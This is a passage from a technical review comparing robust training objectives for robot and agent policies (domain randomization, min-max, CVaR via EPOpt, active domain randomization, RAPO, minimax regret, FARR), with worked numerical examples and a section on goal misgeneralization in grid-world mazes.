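Ordinary training failed on both tasks. The robot didn't reach a standing position, and in the walking test it hardly moved its legs. The adversarial regulariser was enough for standing, and Zhang and colleagues conclude that it could replace domain randomization for that task. In the walking test, the regulariser got the robot to bend and move all four legs, but it performed much worse than in simulation. Domain randomization worked better for walking, although the robot had learned more slowly with it in simulation.

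The result suggests that it helps to train on the specific properties that will differ on the real robot. Walking exposed the robot to noisy and delayed estimates of its position and speed, and the randomized policy had trained with delays of up to 40 ms, while the regulariser's policy had trained with none. But the randomization ranges were also the ranges in which Zhang and colleagues expected the real robot's properties to lie, so domain randomization benefited from a good guess. The experiment doesn't show what would have happened with a poor guess, or with an adversary that could choose mass and delay from the same ranges.

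### Averaging and robust control on a linear system

Robot experiments can't easily separate the objective from everything else that differs between two training methods. Fujinami, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Randomization is Sample Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control*, chose a problem simple enough to analyse mathematically. Its state x changes according to

x(t+1) = A x(t) + B u(t) + w(t),

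where u is the control input and w is random noise. The controller is a matrix K that sets u = Kx. Its cost C(K, θ) is the long-run average of a quadratic penalty on the state and the input, where θ lists the entries of A and B. Lower cost is better.

The designer doesn't know the true entries, θ*. To estimate them, the designer runs N experiments with random inputs, records what happens, and fits θ by least squares. This gives an estimate θ̂ and an ellipsoid G around it that contains θ* with high probability. The ellipsoid shrinks as N grows. There are then three ways to design the controller:

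- **Certainty equivalence** treats θ̂ as if it were exactly right and minimises C(K, θ̂).
- **Domain randomization** draws θ uniformly from the ellipsoid G and minimises the average of C(K, θ).
- **Robust control** minimises, over the same ellipsoid, the largest gap between C(K, θ) and the lowest cost that any controller could achieve on θ.

The measure of success is the excess cost, which is how much more the chosen controller costs on the true system than the best controller for that system. Fujinami and colleagues derive an upper bound on it for each method. Two matrices appear in these bounds. The Fisher information matrix, FI, measures how much one experiment reveals about each unknown, so the estimation errors have a covariance of about FI⁻¹/N. The matrix H measures how steeply the cost rises when the designer builds the controller for slightly wrong parameters. When N is large, the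 main terms are, up to constant factors:

| Method | Leading term of the bound on excess cost |
|---|---|
| Certainty equivalence | tr(H·FI⁻¹)/N |
| Domain randomization | tr(H·FI⁻¹)/N |
| Robust control | d·‖H·FI⁻¹‖/N |

Here d is the number of unknown entries, tr is the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries), and ‖·‖ is the operator norm, which for a diagonal matrix is its largest entry in absolute value. Earlier work had shown that no method can improve on the rate tr(H·FI⁻¹)/N when data are plentiful, so domain randomization is as efficient as possible up to a constant factor.

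A rough calculation shows where the two expressions come from. If the parameters used for the design are wrong by a small error e, the excess cost is about ½ eᵀHe. It has no first-order term because the controller for the true system is already optimal. The ellipsoid contains every e that satisfies

eᵀ(N·FI)e ≤ ρ, with ρ = 16(d + log(2/δ)),

where δ is the allowed probability that the true system lies outside. A uniform draw from this ellipsoid has covariance ρ/(d + 2) · FI⁻¹/N. Since ρ grows roughly in proportion to d, the two cancel, and the average of eᵀHe is about 16·tr(H·FI⁻¹)/N. The largest value of eᵀHe has no such cancellation. It occurs when the whole error lies in the single most harmful direction, and it is about 16·d·‖H·FI⁻¹‖/N.

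For example, suppose a system has ten unknown entries and H·FI⁻¹ is diagonal, with one entry of 1 and nine of 0.01. One unknown is then important or poorly measured, and the other nine barely matter.

- For averaging, tr(H·FI⁻¹) = 1 + 9 × 0.01 = 1.09.
- For robust control, d·‖H·FI⁻¹‖ = 10 × 1 = 10.

The robust term is about nine times as large as the averaging term. If both bounds were tight, robust control would need about nine times as many experiments to reach the same excess cost. With the theorems' constants included and δ at 5%, the full 1/N terms are about 119/N for averaging and 876/N for robust control, a factor of 7.4. Averaging's advantage depends on the unknowns being unequal. If all ten diagonal entries were the same, the two leading terms would be equal. In a diagonal case, the gap can never exceed a factor of d.

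Both expressions are upper bounds, so they don't prove that robust control's excess cost is actually higher. Fujinami and colleagues conjecture that the gap is real, but they have no lower bound for robust control. Their analysis improved the best known upper bound for robust control from a rate of 1/√N to 1/N, so the gap between the known bounds has already narrowed once.

Their robust controller minimises worst-case regret, the gap between its cost and the best achievable cost, because this simplifies the analysis. Standard robust control minimises the worst-case cost itself. The bound therefore doesn't apply directly to the min-max objective J, which doesn't account for the best cost any policy could achieve on a given system.

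With little data, the theory favours robust control. Each bound holds only once N is large enough, and on many systems a much smaller N is enough for robust control. In one example, a single state variable grows by 5% per step without control, so a = 1.05, and control effort is heavily penalised. Suppose the experiments give an estimate of 1.01. The certainty-equivalent controller subtracts 4.24% of the state at each step, which would stabilise a system with a = 1.01. The true system still grows by about 0.8% per step, so its cost is infinite. Robust control over any range between 0.3 and 1.8 that includes the true value selects a controller that stabilises it.

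Averaging should avoid that mistake too. If a controller leaves a positive share of the sampled systems unstable, its average cost is infinite, so domain randomization would not select it. Fujinami and colleagues could not rule out a controller with a finite but very high cost near the true system and a low cost elsewhere, so their proof requires more data for averaging than for either alternative. In the example, the factor that depends on how hard the system is to control is about 10⁸ for robust control and 10²² for averaging. In practice, far fewer experiments would be enough than these factors suggest, and Fujinami and colleagues stress that the conditions are sufficient, not necessary.

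In simulations of a system with three state variables, over 500 random repetitions, both averaging and robust control stabilised the system with fewer experiments than certainty equivalence. As data accumulated, the excess cost of averaging fell faster than that of robust control, and eventually as fast as that of certainty equivalence. In a second simulation, of a nonlinear pendulum, averaging again beat certainty equivalence when data were scarce, but this test didn't include robust control.

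The analysis also assumes that the real system is linear and that the ellipsoid very probably contains it. A robot with play in its gears is not linear, and collecting more data would not fix the mismatch. Fujinami and colleagues note that many roboticists value domain randomization because it seems to tolerate such errors, but they leave the question for future work.

### Choosing how far to randomise

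The most common objection to domain randomization is that someone has to choose the ranges. When Zhang and colleagues randomized the gains of the A1 robot's motor controllers over a wide range, the policy failed to learn even in simulation. With a narrow range, it learned but did not transfer to the real robot. In Vinitsky and colleagues' half-cheetah experiments, the ranking also depended on the friction range.

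Vuong and colleagues tested how much a better choice of parameter distributions could improve a policy's return. They treated one simulator, DART, as the training environment and another, MuJoCo, as a stand-in for reality. They randomized 9 parameters for a simulated hopper and 15 for a walker, including masses, damping and gravity. Each parameter initially had a normal distribution centred on DART's value with a variance of 1. A search procedure then repeatedly adjusted the means and variances, trained a policy by domain randomization, and measured its return in MuJoCo.

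Policies trained with the optimised distributions earned on average 102% more reward on the hopper and 80% more on the walker than policies trained with the initial ones. Across five repetitions, the smallest gains were 28% and 19%, respectively. The initial distributions were defaults that used no knowledge of the robots, so the gains would probably have been smaller had the search started from an expert's guess. The search also needed repeated trials in the target environment. On a physical robot, these trials use up time and hardware, and avoiding them is a major reason for training in simulation.

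Hamed and colleagues tested whether making every range wide is safer, using 18 simulated control tasks. They trained policies without randomization and at four levels of it, multiplying each physical property by a random factor. They then tested the policies on 15 fixed systems close to the standard one and 15 shifted systems further away.

| Range | Mass | Damping | Motor strength | Friction | Length |
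|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 0.85–1.15 | 0.70–1.50 | 0.85–1.15 | 0.70–1.30 | 0.95–1.05 |
| Moderate | 0.80–1.20 | 0.60–1.70 | 0.80–1.20 | 0.60–1.40 | 0.90–1.10 |
| Broad | 0.70–1.30 | 0.50–2.00 | 0.70–1.30 | 0.50–1.50 | 0.85–1.15 |
| Extensive | 0.50–1.80 | 0.30–3.00 | 0.50–1.60 | 0.30–2.00 | 0.80–1.20 |
| Shifted test systems | 0.70–0.85 or 1.15–1.30 | 0.50–0.70 or 1.50–2.00 | 0.70–0.85 or 1.15–1.30 | 0.50–0.70 or 1.30–1.50 | 0.85–0.95 or 1.05–1.15 |

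Although the broad and extensive ranges cover all the shifted test systems and the narrow ranges cover none, the wider ranges did not reliably perform better. On a task where a simulated finger spins an object, narrow randomization did well on the shifted systems with all three learning algorithms. On other tasks, randomization helped some algorithms a great deal, but too much of it hurt them. Near the standard system, narrow randomization often did better than no randomization, but widening the ranges further could undo part of the gain.

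Hamed and colleagues explain this as a trade-off. A wider range exposes the policy to more kinds of system, but makes the learning problem harder and leaves less experience of each kind. Their results come only from simulation, and they report the best training run for each setting, so an engineer with a single run might do worse. The results still count against treating coverage as a guarantee, because a policy can perform badly on a system it trained on many times.

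The linear analysis gives another reason to keep the sampling ranges narrow. For any sampling distribution centred on the estimate and narrow enough for the proof to apply, the bound on excess cost includes the term 2·tr(V·H), where V is the distribution's covariance. Halving the width of every range cuts this term to a quarter. The term also shrinks as experiments accumulate if the designer uses the ellipsoid G, but not if the designer fixes the ranges by hand.

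This supports the advice in *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* to measure the important properties first and then randomise what remains uncertain. Wide ranges can make a policy cautious, which matters most when the task needs speed or precision. The notes also recommend keeping combinations of parameters plausible. For instance, if heavier robots in a product line have stronger motors, drawing mass and motor strength independently will produce many heavy robots with weak motors, which the policy never needs to handle. Muratore and colleagues suggest starting with a few parameters judged essential from prior knowledge, and including one whose value is visible, such as the size of a part, to check that the simulator applies the settings correctly.

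None of this removes the need for judgement, but min-max training doesn't remove it either, because it needs an uncertainty set too.

### Randomization for software agents

The same approach has recently spread to language models that call software tools. In *AgentRobustBench* (Zhou, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), the uncertain system is the software around the model, where users make typing errors, two tools share a name, descriptions are misleading, and services time out. The researchers used an existing reinforcement learning method to retrain a 3-billion-parameter model on about 4,000 examples. They left the training code unchanged and replaced the clean examples with versions altered in one of 16 ways, chosen uniformly at random.

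They compared the result with the published model that the same method had produced from clean data. On 3,522 altered test cases, accuracy rose from 40.4% to 46.3%. On 199 clean cases the two models scored almost the same, at 63.8% and 64.3%, so the added robustness did not noticeably reduce accuracy in ordinary use. Typing errors have little effect on most models, and randomization made little difference on cases with typing errors or duplicate tool names. The gains were mainly on cases where tool descriptions were misleading or a tool failed while running.

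The gain on running failures is surprising because the training data contained none. When its first call failed, the randomized model recovered in about 41% of cases, compared with 32% for the model trained on clean data. It gave up without making a second call in about 240 cases, compared with 380, but it made slightly more wrong calls, about 462 compared with 428. Zhou and colleagues think that training on difficult inputs taught the model to keep trying.

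The tests covered only single-turn tasks and one small model, and the main comparison was with clean training, not min-max training. They show that averaging over altered conditions can help outside robotics and that some of the benefit can extend to conditions nobody sampled.

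## Objectives between the average and the worst case

In the ten-system example, domain randomization gives the tenth system 10% of the weight, while min-max training gives it all the weight for any policy that does worst there. A designer may want a compromise that guards against rare failures without losing too much return on the other systems. Some methods give hard systems extra weight, up to a limit. Others replace the return with regret, the gap to the best achievable return, so that a system on which every policy fails no longer affects the choice of policy.

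### Training on the worst fraction of systems

CVaR is the average return over the worst cases, where the fraction of cases included is chosen in advance. Changing that fraction moves the objective anywhere from the average to the minimum. If the ten systems are equally likely and the fraction is 20%, only each policy's two worst systems count. Policy A scores 100 and 0 on them, an average of 50, and policy B scores 80 on both, so CVaR training selects B.

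| Fraction counted | CVaR of policy A | CVaR of policy B |
|---|---|---|
| 100% (the average) | 90 | 80 |
| 50% | 80 | 80 |
| 20% | 50 | 80 |
| 10% (the minimum) | 0 | 80 |

More generally, if the tenth system has probability p and CVaR averages over the worst fraction f of systems, policy A's CVaR is 100(1 − p/f) whenever p is no larger than f. A then beats B when p is below f/5. With f at 10%, A wins only if fewer than 2% of machines resemble the tenth system, compared with 20% under plain averaging. CVaR is stricter than the average, but a policy that fails completely on some systems can still win if those systems are rare enough.

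CVaR also equals the lowest average that a policy can get when an adversary may multiply the probability of any system by up to 1/f. With f at 20%, the adversary can raise the tenth system's probability from 10% to 50%, which brings A's average down to 50. A policy's CVaR is therefore a lower bound on its average under every distribution within that limit. The minimum score is a lower bound for all distributions on the set.

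Rajeswaran, Ghotra and colleagues (2016), in *EPOpt*, turned this objective into a training method for neural-network policies. Each round has four steps:

1. Draw 240 systems at random from the distribution P.
2. Run the current policy for one episode on each system.
3. Rank the episodes by return and keep the lowest fraction, for example the lowest 24 when f is 10%.
4. Update the policy on those episodes only, using TRPO, the same learning algorithm as in RARL.

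The method needs no second network because it finds hard systems by random sampling. It only approximates CVaR over systems because step 3 ranks single episodes, so an unlucky episode on an easy system can be selected ahead of a lucky one on a hard system.

The obvious drawback is wasted data. With f at 10%, the trainer simulates 240 episodes and discards 216. The remaining 24 also give a noisier update. If the episodes are independent and equally noisy, the error in their average shrinks with the square root of their number, so 24 episodes give about 3.2 times the noise of 240. Keeping 240 episodes per update would require simulating 2,400.

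Small fractions also made learning unstable when Rajeswaran and colleagues used them from the start. They think an update on poor episodes mostly teaches the policy what to avoid, which may limit the exploration it needs to find good behaviour. They therefore trained on all the episodes at first and introduced the smaller fraction later. They also found that the update needs a good baseline, an estimate of the expected return that the learner subtracts from the actual return. Without one, performance fell quickly after the switch to the smaller fraction.

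### What a smaller fraction gains

To compare fractions, Rajeswaran and colleagues trained a simulated hopper while varying its torso mass, ground friction, joint damping and joint inertia. They trained each policy for 100 rounds on all the episodes and another 100 on the chosen fraction, then tested it on a grid of systems. A policy's 10th percentile return is the return it exceeds in 90% of cases.

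| Fraction kept | Episodes per update | Mean return | 10th percentile | 5th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 240 | 3,224 | 1,354 | 1,198 |
| 50% | 120 | 3,122 | 1,196 | 984 |
| 20% | 48 | 3,097 | 1,833 | 1,527 |
| 10% | 24 | 3,063 | 2,848 | 1,618 |
| 5% | 12 | 2,889 | 2,633 | 1,662 |

Keeping only the worst 10% of episodes instead of all of them lowered the mean by 5% and more than doubled the 10th percentile, which is a very good tradeoff for most purposes. Keeping only the worst 5% lowered the mean by another 6% and raised only the 5th percentile, and only slightly. Keeping half the episodes was worse than keeping all of them on every measure in the table. The table has one set of figures per fraction, so some of this unevenness may be due to chance.

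Sampling many systems raised the mean return more than using a more cautious objective did. A policy trained on a single average hopper had a mean return of 1,710 and a 10th percentile of 414. Plain averaging over sampled systems raised these to 3,224 and 1,354.

Some of the robustness carried over to a property that never varied in training. In another test, the torso mass was fixed during training and only the other three parameters varied. The policy trained on the worst 10% still worked across a broad range of masses, though less well than when the mass had varied too.

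CVaR is less useful against very rare disasters. Suppose one system in a thousand is like the tenth system, on which A scores 0. With f at 10%, A's CVaR is 99, so CVaR selects A by a wide margin. It selects B only if f is below 0.5%, and keeping 24 episodes per update at f = 0.5% requires sampling 4,800. A batch of 240 draws would include no such system 79% of the time.

Data from the target machine can also improve P itself. Rajeswaran and colleagues tested this on a simulated target hopper whose mass and friction were far from the values most likely under P. After each episode on the target, they gave more weight to the parameter values that best explained its motion. After five episodes, the policy could hop without falling, and after eleven it performed well. They estimate that learning from scratch on the target would have taken more than 20,000 episodes to reach the same performance.

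### Learning which systems to sample

A trainer can try to sample the useful systems more often instead of simulating many systems and discarding most of the results. Mehta, Diaz and colleagues did this in *Active Domain Randomization* (2019) while still maximising average return. In the ten-system example, averaging would select B if the sampler raised the tenth system's share from 10% to more than 20%.

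The sampler is a group of small neural networks that propose system parameters within the designer's ranges. The policy runs once on each proposed system and once on a reference system with the simulator's default settings. Another network, the discriminator, then predicts which system produced the recorded motion. The sampler earns a high reward when the discriminator correctly identifies the proposed system, which means that the policy behaves differently there than on the reference system. As the policy improves on the proposed systems, its motion becomes more like its motion on the reference system, the reward falls, and the sampler moves on to other systems. The sampler's learning rule also keeps the small networks different from one another so that they continue to propose varied systems.

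The sampler therefore searches for unusual behaviour, which may not coincide with low return. For example, a lander with a powerful engine may move differently from the default lander and still touch down safely. However, this design avoids RARL's zero-sum game, which Mehta and colleagues consider a source of unstable training.

One test of active sampling used a simulated lunar lander whose main engine strength ranged from 8 to 20, with a default of 13. Weaker engines make landing harder. Policies trained with uniform sampling failed at the weak end of the range, while those trained with active sampling performed almost as well as a policy trained only on a hand-picked range of 8 to 11. The active sampler chose engine strengths almost uniformly for the first 650,000 training steps, then concentrated on strong engines until the policy had learned to land with them, and finally turned to weak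 ones.

The method also helped when the test systems were outside the training ranges. In a task where a robot arm pushes a puck, the puck slides after contact in only about a quarter of the training systems, which makes the puck harder to control. The method sampled the most slippery systems more often. The resulting policies did better than those trained on uniformly sampled systems in all but one region of the test range, with less variation between runs.

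Mehta and colleagues tested five policies per method on two tasks with a real robot arm, running each policy on 25 random goals for every torque or friction setting. Active sampling did as well as or better than uniform sampling, and its results were more consistent. This is evidence for changing the sampling distribution, but not for min-max training, which they did not test on the arm.

Including impossible systems in the range made the policy useless. When the engine range started at 6 instead of 8, the sampler concentrated on engines too weak to land safely. Mehta and colleagues present this partly as a benefit, because the engineer can see from the samples which part of the range to remove. That worked with one parameter, where the pattern was easy to see on a graph.

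### Reweighting an ensemble by difficulty

Kim and Sreenath (2026), in *Robust Adversarial Policy Optimization Under Dynamics Uncertainty*, use a formula to shift weight towards hard systems. Their method, RAPO, starts with an ensemble, a finite collection of simulators with different physical parameters. System k has an initial weight ρ(k) and a score h(k), which is lower when the policy does worse there. The new weight is

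w(k) = ρ(k) · exp(−β h(k)) / Σ ρ(j) · exp(−β h(j)), with the sum over all systems j.

At β = 0 the weights don't change, and as β grows they concentrate on the worst system. In the ten-system example, with return as the score, the tenth system's weight under policy A is 10% at β = 0, 45% at β = 0.02 and 94% at β = 0.05. Policy B scores the same on every system, so its weights are the same for every β.

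The designer sets β indirectly, by limiting the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of the new weights from the old ones. KL divergence is a standard measure of the difference between two distributions. The program then searches for the β at which the divergence reaches this limit. With ten equal initial weights, a limit of 0 gives plain averaging, and a limit of about 2.3 lets all the weight go to one system. The 45% weight above corresponds to a limit of about 0.41. Unlike EPOpt, the formula never gives an easy system a weight of exactly zero.

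To limit the computation needed for scoring, the method simulates only one step in every system from a sample of recent states and actions. A network that predicts future return then scores the resulting states, so the scores are only as accurate as its predictions. RAPO also has a per-step component, in which a second network determines how much extra weight the learning target gives to bad next states.

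Kim and Sreenath tested RAPO on a simulated two-legged walker by scaling its mass, inertia, friction or motor torque. Training covered scales from 0.8 to 1.2, and tests covered 0.5 to 1.5. RAPO roughly matched ordinary training inside the training range, and kept more of its return than domain randomization, RARL or EPOpt outside it.

They also removed parts of the method to see which ones mattered. With the per-step network in place, removing the reweighting made little difference at scales from 0.9 to 1.1, but performance declined more outside that range. Removing both led to the steepest decline. No version had reweighting alone, because the version without the per-step network still leaned towards bad next states, using a slower numerical search. The experiment supports reweighting as an addition to per-step training, but it doesn't show how well reweighting would do by itself.

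In the second test, a simulated quadrotor had to move a hanging load along a set path. Training used loads of up to 0.25 kg on cables of up to 0.5 m. The harder test used 0.5 kg and 1 m, with disturbances twice as large.

| Method | Crashes outside training range | Tracking error outside it (cm) | Tracking error inside it (cm) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAPO | 0% | 9.4 | 7.6 |
| Domain randomization | 12% | 14.6 | 7.8 |
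| EPOpt | 16% | 13.9 | 9.1 |
| RARL | 25% | 15.2 | 8.4 |
| Ordinary training | 40% | 18.2 | 7.5 |

RAPO's impressive result comes from the full method. EPOpt, which relies on the worst fraction alone, tracked the path slightly better than domain randomization in the harder test but worse inside the training range. It also crashed a little more often. The crash rates come from a small sample. Kim and Sreenath report 20 episodes, but that can't be the full count because 12% of 20 isn't a whole number. Even with no crashes in 20 episodes, the true rate could be above 10%. RAPO needs more computation per step than ordinary training because it simulates the whole ensemble.

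### Regret and the eleventh system

All the methods so far judge a system by how badly the policy does there, or by how unusual its behaviour looks. None of them can tell a system that needs more practice from one that no policy can handle. Regret makes this distinction:

regret of π on ξ = (highest J that any policy can achieve on ξ) − J(π, ξ).

Minimax regret training seeks the policy with the smallest maximum regret over the uncertainty set. Suppose the best achievable score is 100 on each of the first nine systems and 80 on the tenth. Policy A matches the best score on the first nine and falls 80 short on the tenth, so its maximum regret is 80. Policy B falls 20 short on each of the first nine and matches the best score on the tenth, so its maximum regret is 20. Minimax regret training therefore selects B, as would maximizing the minimum score.

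The two objectives give different results when one system is impossible, like the eleventh one described earlier. Suppose this time that every policy scores 0 on it.

| | Systems 1 to 9 | System 10 | System 11 | Average | Minimum | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best achievable | 100 | 80 | 0 | | | |
| Policy A | 100 | 0 | 0 | 81.8 | 0 | 80 |
| Policy B | 80 | 80 | 0 | 72.7 | 0 | 20 |

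Both policies now have a minimum score of 0, but regret still distinguishes them because every policy has zero regret on a system where the best possible score is 0. CVaR can also distinguish them if the fraction is large enough. For example, over the worst two of the eleven systems, A averages 0 and B averages 40.

Regret is harder to compute than return because it requires the best achievable score on every system. In 2020, Dennis and colleagues proposed PAIRED, which estimates this score with a separate policy. An adversary then looks for systems with a large gap between the estimate and the main policy's return. The gap is 0 on the eleventh system, where both policies score 0, and large on the tenth if the separate policy has learned to handle it and the main policy has not. If neither policy has learned the tenth system yet, the estimated regret there is also 0, so the adversary has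 no incentive to choose it.

Lanier and colleagues have a different objection, that minimax regret doesn't generally prepare a policy for the hardest tasks it may face. Suppose a policy scores 30 on a difficult system where the best possible score is 35, and 70 on an easy one where the best is 100. Regret training focuses on the easy system, because the policy loses 30 points there and only 5 on the difficult one. If a score below 35 means that the robot falls, the designer would probably rather gain the 5 points on the difficult system.

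### Excluding impossible systems

Lanier and colleagues' own method, Feasible Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning (FARR), keeps the min-max objective but is designed to exclude impossible systems. The designer chooses a threshold λ, and a system is feasible if some policy can achieve a return of at least λ on it. The adversary may still propose an infeasible system, but it receives a large penalty for doing so. With a threshold of 50, the eleventh system in the example is infeasible, and B again has the higher minimum, 80 against A's 0. With a threshold of 90, the tenth system is also infeasible, and A has the higher minimum, 100 against B's 80. The threshold therefore matters as much as the boundary of the uncertainty set did before, though a single minimum score may be easier to choose than a range for every parameter.

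A grid world with lava around a small platform shows why the impossible cases matter. The agent must find a hidden goal. It loses 1 point per step for up to 20 steps, or 15 points if it steps into the lava, which ends the episode. The adversary places the goal and can put it in the lava. Under min-max training, the adversary learned to put the goal in the lava every time, and the agent learned to jump into the lava at once instead of losing more points in a useless search. Domain randomization produced the same behaviour because most of the possible goals were in the lava. Regret training mostly used goals on the platform, but the agent's worst score on those goals was still below the best possible. With the threshold at −10, FARR achieved the highest worst score on the reachable goals.

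Lanier and colleagues found much the same on three simulated robots (a half-cheetah, a hopper and a walker) under random horizontal forces. The adversary could choose force distributions so severe that useful movement was virtually impossible, so min-max training consistently failed. FARR trained policies with good worst-case returns over the feasible forces at three thresholds per robot. Domain randomization and regret training each did well in only some of these cases, though both did well for the hopper at the highest threshold. The scoring used the same thresholds as FARR's training, which favours FARR, but the test is fair if the designer knows what level of difficulty to expect.

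FARR's main drawback is the computation needed to determine which systems are feasible. For each candidate system, it trains an extra policy to estimate the best achievable return. It also proposes candidates at random, three per round in the experiments, and then finds the most damaging mixture of them. Lanier and colleagues list a more direct search as future work. Random proposals may be enough for two force parameters, but they are unlikely to find rare harmful combinations when there are many parameters.

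### Rare systems and the wrong goal

Averaging can also leave a policy pursuing the wrong goal. Suppose a mouse in a simulated maze earns a reward for reaching a piece of cheese, and the cheese is nearly always in the top-left corner. A policy that always runs to that corner gets almost the full average return, even though it goes to the wrong place when the cheese is elsewhere. Researchers call this goal misgeneralization, because the policy keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them for an unintended goal.

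*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) compared averaging with minimax regret on this problem. The systems are maze layouts, called levels. In a distinguishing level, a policy that is perfect for the substitute goal (reach the corner) can fall more than C short of the best return for the true goal (reach the cheese). In all other levels, every policy that is perfect for the substitute goal is also perfect for the true one. Let α be the share of distinguishing levels in training and β their share in later use. Returns range from 0 to 1, and training stops within ε of the best value of its objective.

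Their theorem on averaging states that if α is no larger than ε, training can end with a policy that perfectly pursues the substitute goal in later use and falls more than βC short of the best true return. The proof takes a policy that pursues the substitute goal everywhere:

- In training, it loses nothing on ordinary levels and at most 1 on each distinguishing level. Its average is therefore at most α below the best, which is within ε.
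- In later use, it loses more than C on a share β of the levels, so its average is more than βC below the best.

A theorem on minimax regret states that if a policy's worst-case regret is within ε of the minimum possible, its true return in later use is within ε of the best possible, whatever the mix of levels. The policy can observe the whole level, so some policy is optimal on every level and the minimum worst-case regret is 0. A policy trained to within ε of that minimum therefore has a regret of at most ε on each level, and so an average regret of at most ε under any mix.

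For example, suppose ε is 0.01, α is 0.5%, C is 0.5, and every level in later use is distinguishing. Averaging then permits a policy that loses more than 0.5 in later use, while minimax regret permits a loss of at most 0.01.

The comparison slightly favors minimax regret, because getting within 0.01 of the best on every level is much harder than doing so on average. Averaging could give a similar guarantee if training were more exact. A policy within ε of the best average loses at most ε/α on average over the distinguishing levels in training. To limit that loss to 0.01 in the example, ε would have to be 0.00005, which is 200 times stricter. The theorem on averaging also shows only that training can produce the wrong policy.

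The assumption that the policy observes the level is less realistic for robots. A mouse can see where the cheese is, but a robot usually can't observe its floor's friction directly. A single policy may then be unable to perform optimally on every system, so the lowest achievable worst-case regret may be well above 0. Abdel Sadek and colleagues extend their theorem to this case, but the permitted loss grows by that unavoidable regret.

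### The grid-world experiments

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested the theory in three kinds of maze, each 13 squares wide and 13 high:

| Maze | True goal | Substitute goal | Distinguishing levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the Corner | Reach the cheese | Reach the top-left corner | Cheese away from the corner |
| Cheese on a Dish | Reach the cheese | Reach the dish | Cheese and dish apart |
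| Keys and Chests | Open chests, which uses up keys | Collect keys as well as open chests | 10 keys and 3 chests, instead of 3 keys and 10 chests |

They varied the share of distinguishing levels in training from 0.001% to 10%, with 0% and 100% for comparison, and tested each policy on 256 distinguishing levels. All the policies learned with PPO. The methods differed in how they chose levels:

- Domain randomization drew them at random from the training mix.
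- Robust prioritized level replay (PLR) also drew random levels, but stored those with the highest estimated regret and trained only on the stored ones.
- ACCEL did the same and also made small random changes to stored levels, such as adding a wall or moving the mouse's starting point. In the main experiments, these changes never turned an ordinary level into a distinguishing one.

Policies trained with domain randomization pursued the substitute goal on distinguishing levels unless those levels made up about 10% of training in Cheese in the Corner and in Keys and Chests, or about 1% in Cheese on a Dish. Below those shares, the policies still did well on ordinary levels. Much longer training helped only slightly in Cheese on a Dish. The designers had made policies especially likely to learn the substitute goal in that maze by repeating the dish's position six times in the input, so the exact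 threshold has little meaning outside the experiment.

In Cheese in the Corner, every regret-based method succeeded with 1% distinguishing levels, and some succeeded with fewer. They usually succeeded by training on distinguishing levels far more often than these appeared in the original mix. The strongest combination, ACCEL with exact regret, was robust in all three mazes at every share of distinguishing levels above zero, down to one in 100,000.

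The regret-based methods still depended on finding a distinguishing level. PLR can't replay a level it has never drawn, so it did worse as distinguishing levels became rarer. In a separate experiment, ACCEL could also create distinguishing levels through changes such as moving the cheese. It then learned the true goal even when the original mix contained no distinguishing levels.

### Where the regret estimates fell short

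ACCEL's best results relied on knowing the highest possible return in each maze, which the program calculated exactly by finding the best route. A robot engineer would rarely have this information. The more practical estimate was the highest return that any attempt had achieved on the level so far, minus the current policy's average return.

This estimate worked poorly in Keys and Chests, where domain randomization did better than ACCEL. If a level contains three chests and no attempt, including the current policy's, has opened more than one, the estimated regret of a policy that opens one is 0, although it could open two more. Distinguishing levels were especially prone to this error because they had few chests, so the policy seldom got a high return there by luck. ACCEL therefore did not select these levels more often than they appeared in the original mix. Its ability to alter levels seems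 to have made matters worse, since the biased estimates harmed ACCEL even more than PLR.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest estimating the best return with a separate policy, as PAIRED does, or with a network that predicts future returns. Either could still underestimate regret on a system that no policy has learned to handle. With exact regret, ACCEL succeeded in Keys and Chests too, so its failure there came from the regret estimate, not the minimax regret objective.

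## How the number of uncertain quantities changes the argument

Prioritized level replay can't learn from a distinguishing level that it never draws, and every method that relies on random sampling has the same weakness. This weakness matters more when more quantities are uncertain. With one or two uncertain parameters, a few dozen random draws will usually include a bad system, so training an adversary to find one may be unnecessary. A disturbance that can change at every time step adds many more uncertain quantities, and random draws may never come close to the worst case.

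### Few parameters and random coverage

*Wasserstein Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Abdullah, Ren and colleagues, 2019) proposes a min-max method and addresses the objection that one could question the need for a min-max objective when only a few simulator parameters vary, because a trainer could sample some systems and find a policy that does well on average. The paper answers that sampling is "hardly applicable" beyond a few parameters, where a gradient-guided search is more efficient. Its example of the sampling approach is EPOpt, although EPOpt trains on the worst fraction of the sampled systems, not on the average.

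A simple calculation supports both the objection and the answer. Suppose a policy fails only when each of d parameters lies in a particular fifth of its range, for example when the torso is in the heaviest fifth and the floor is in the most slippery fifth. With independent uniform draws, the failing systems make up a share of 0.2^d. The chance that n draws all miss them is (1 − 0.2^d)^n, so a 95% chance of at least one hit requires

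n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − 0.2^d).

| Parameters that must all be bad | Failing share of systems | Draws for a 95% chance of one hit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 14 |
| 2 | 4% | 74 |
| 3 | 0.8% | 373 |
| 5 | 0.032% | 9,361 |
| 10 | about 1 in 10 million | about 29 million |

With two uncertain parameters, a single EPOpt batch of 240 systems is more than enough to include a failing one. With three, the 2,048 parallel simulators that Hamed and colleagues used with PPO would almost always include one. With ten, the same simulators would have to run more than 14,000 rounds of episodes for a 95% chance of sampling a single failing system, and one failure among 29 million episodes would have almost no effect on the policy. Mehta and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that the training experience needed grows exponentially with the number of randomized parameters.

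This calculation depends on how many parameters have to go wrong together, which may be far fewer than the trainer randomizes. If a simulator varies ten parameters but the robot falls only when torso mass and friction are both bad, the failing share stays at 4% and 74 draws are enough. If any one of ten bad values makes the robot fall, 89% of the systems fail and the trainer will almost certainly sample some of them. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* recommends measuring parameters accurately before training, which also helps because it leaves fewer of them uncertain.

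### Pushes that add up over an episode

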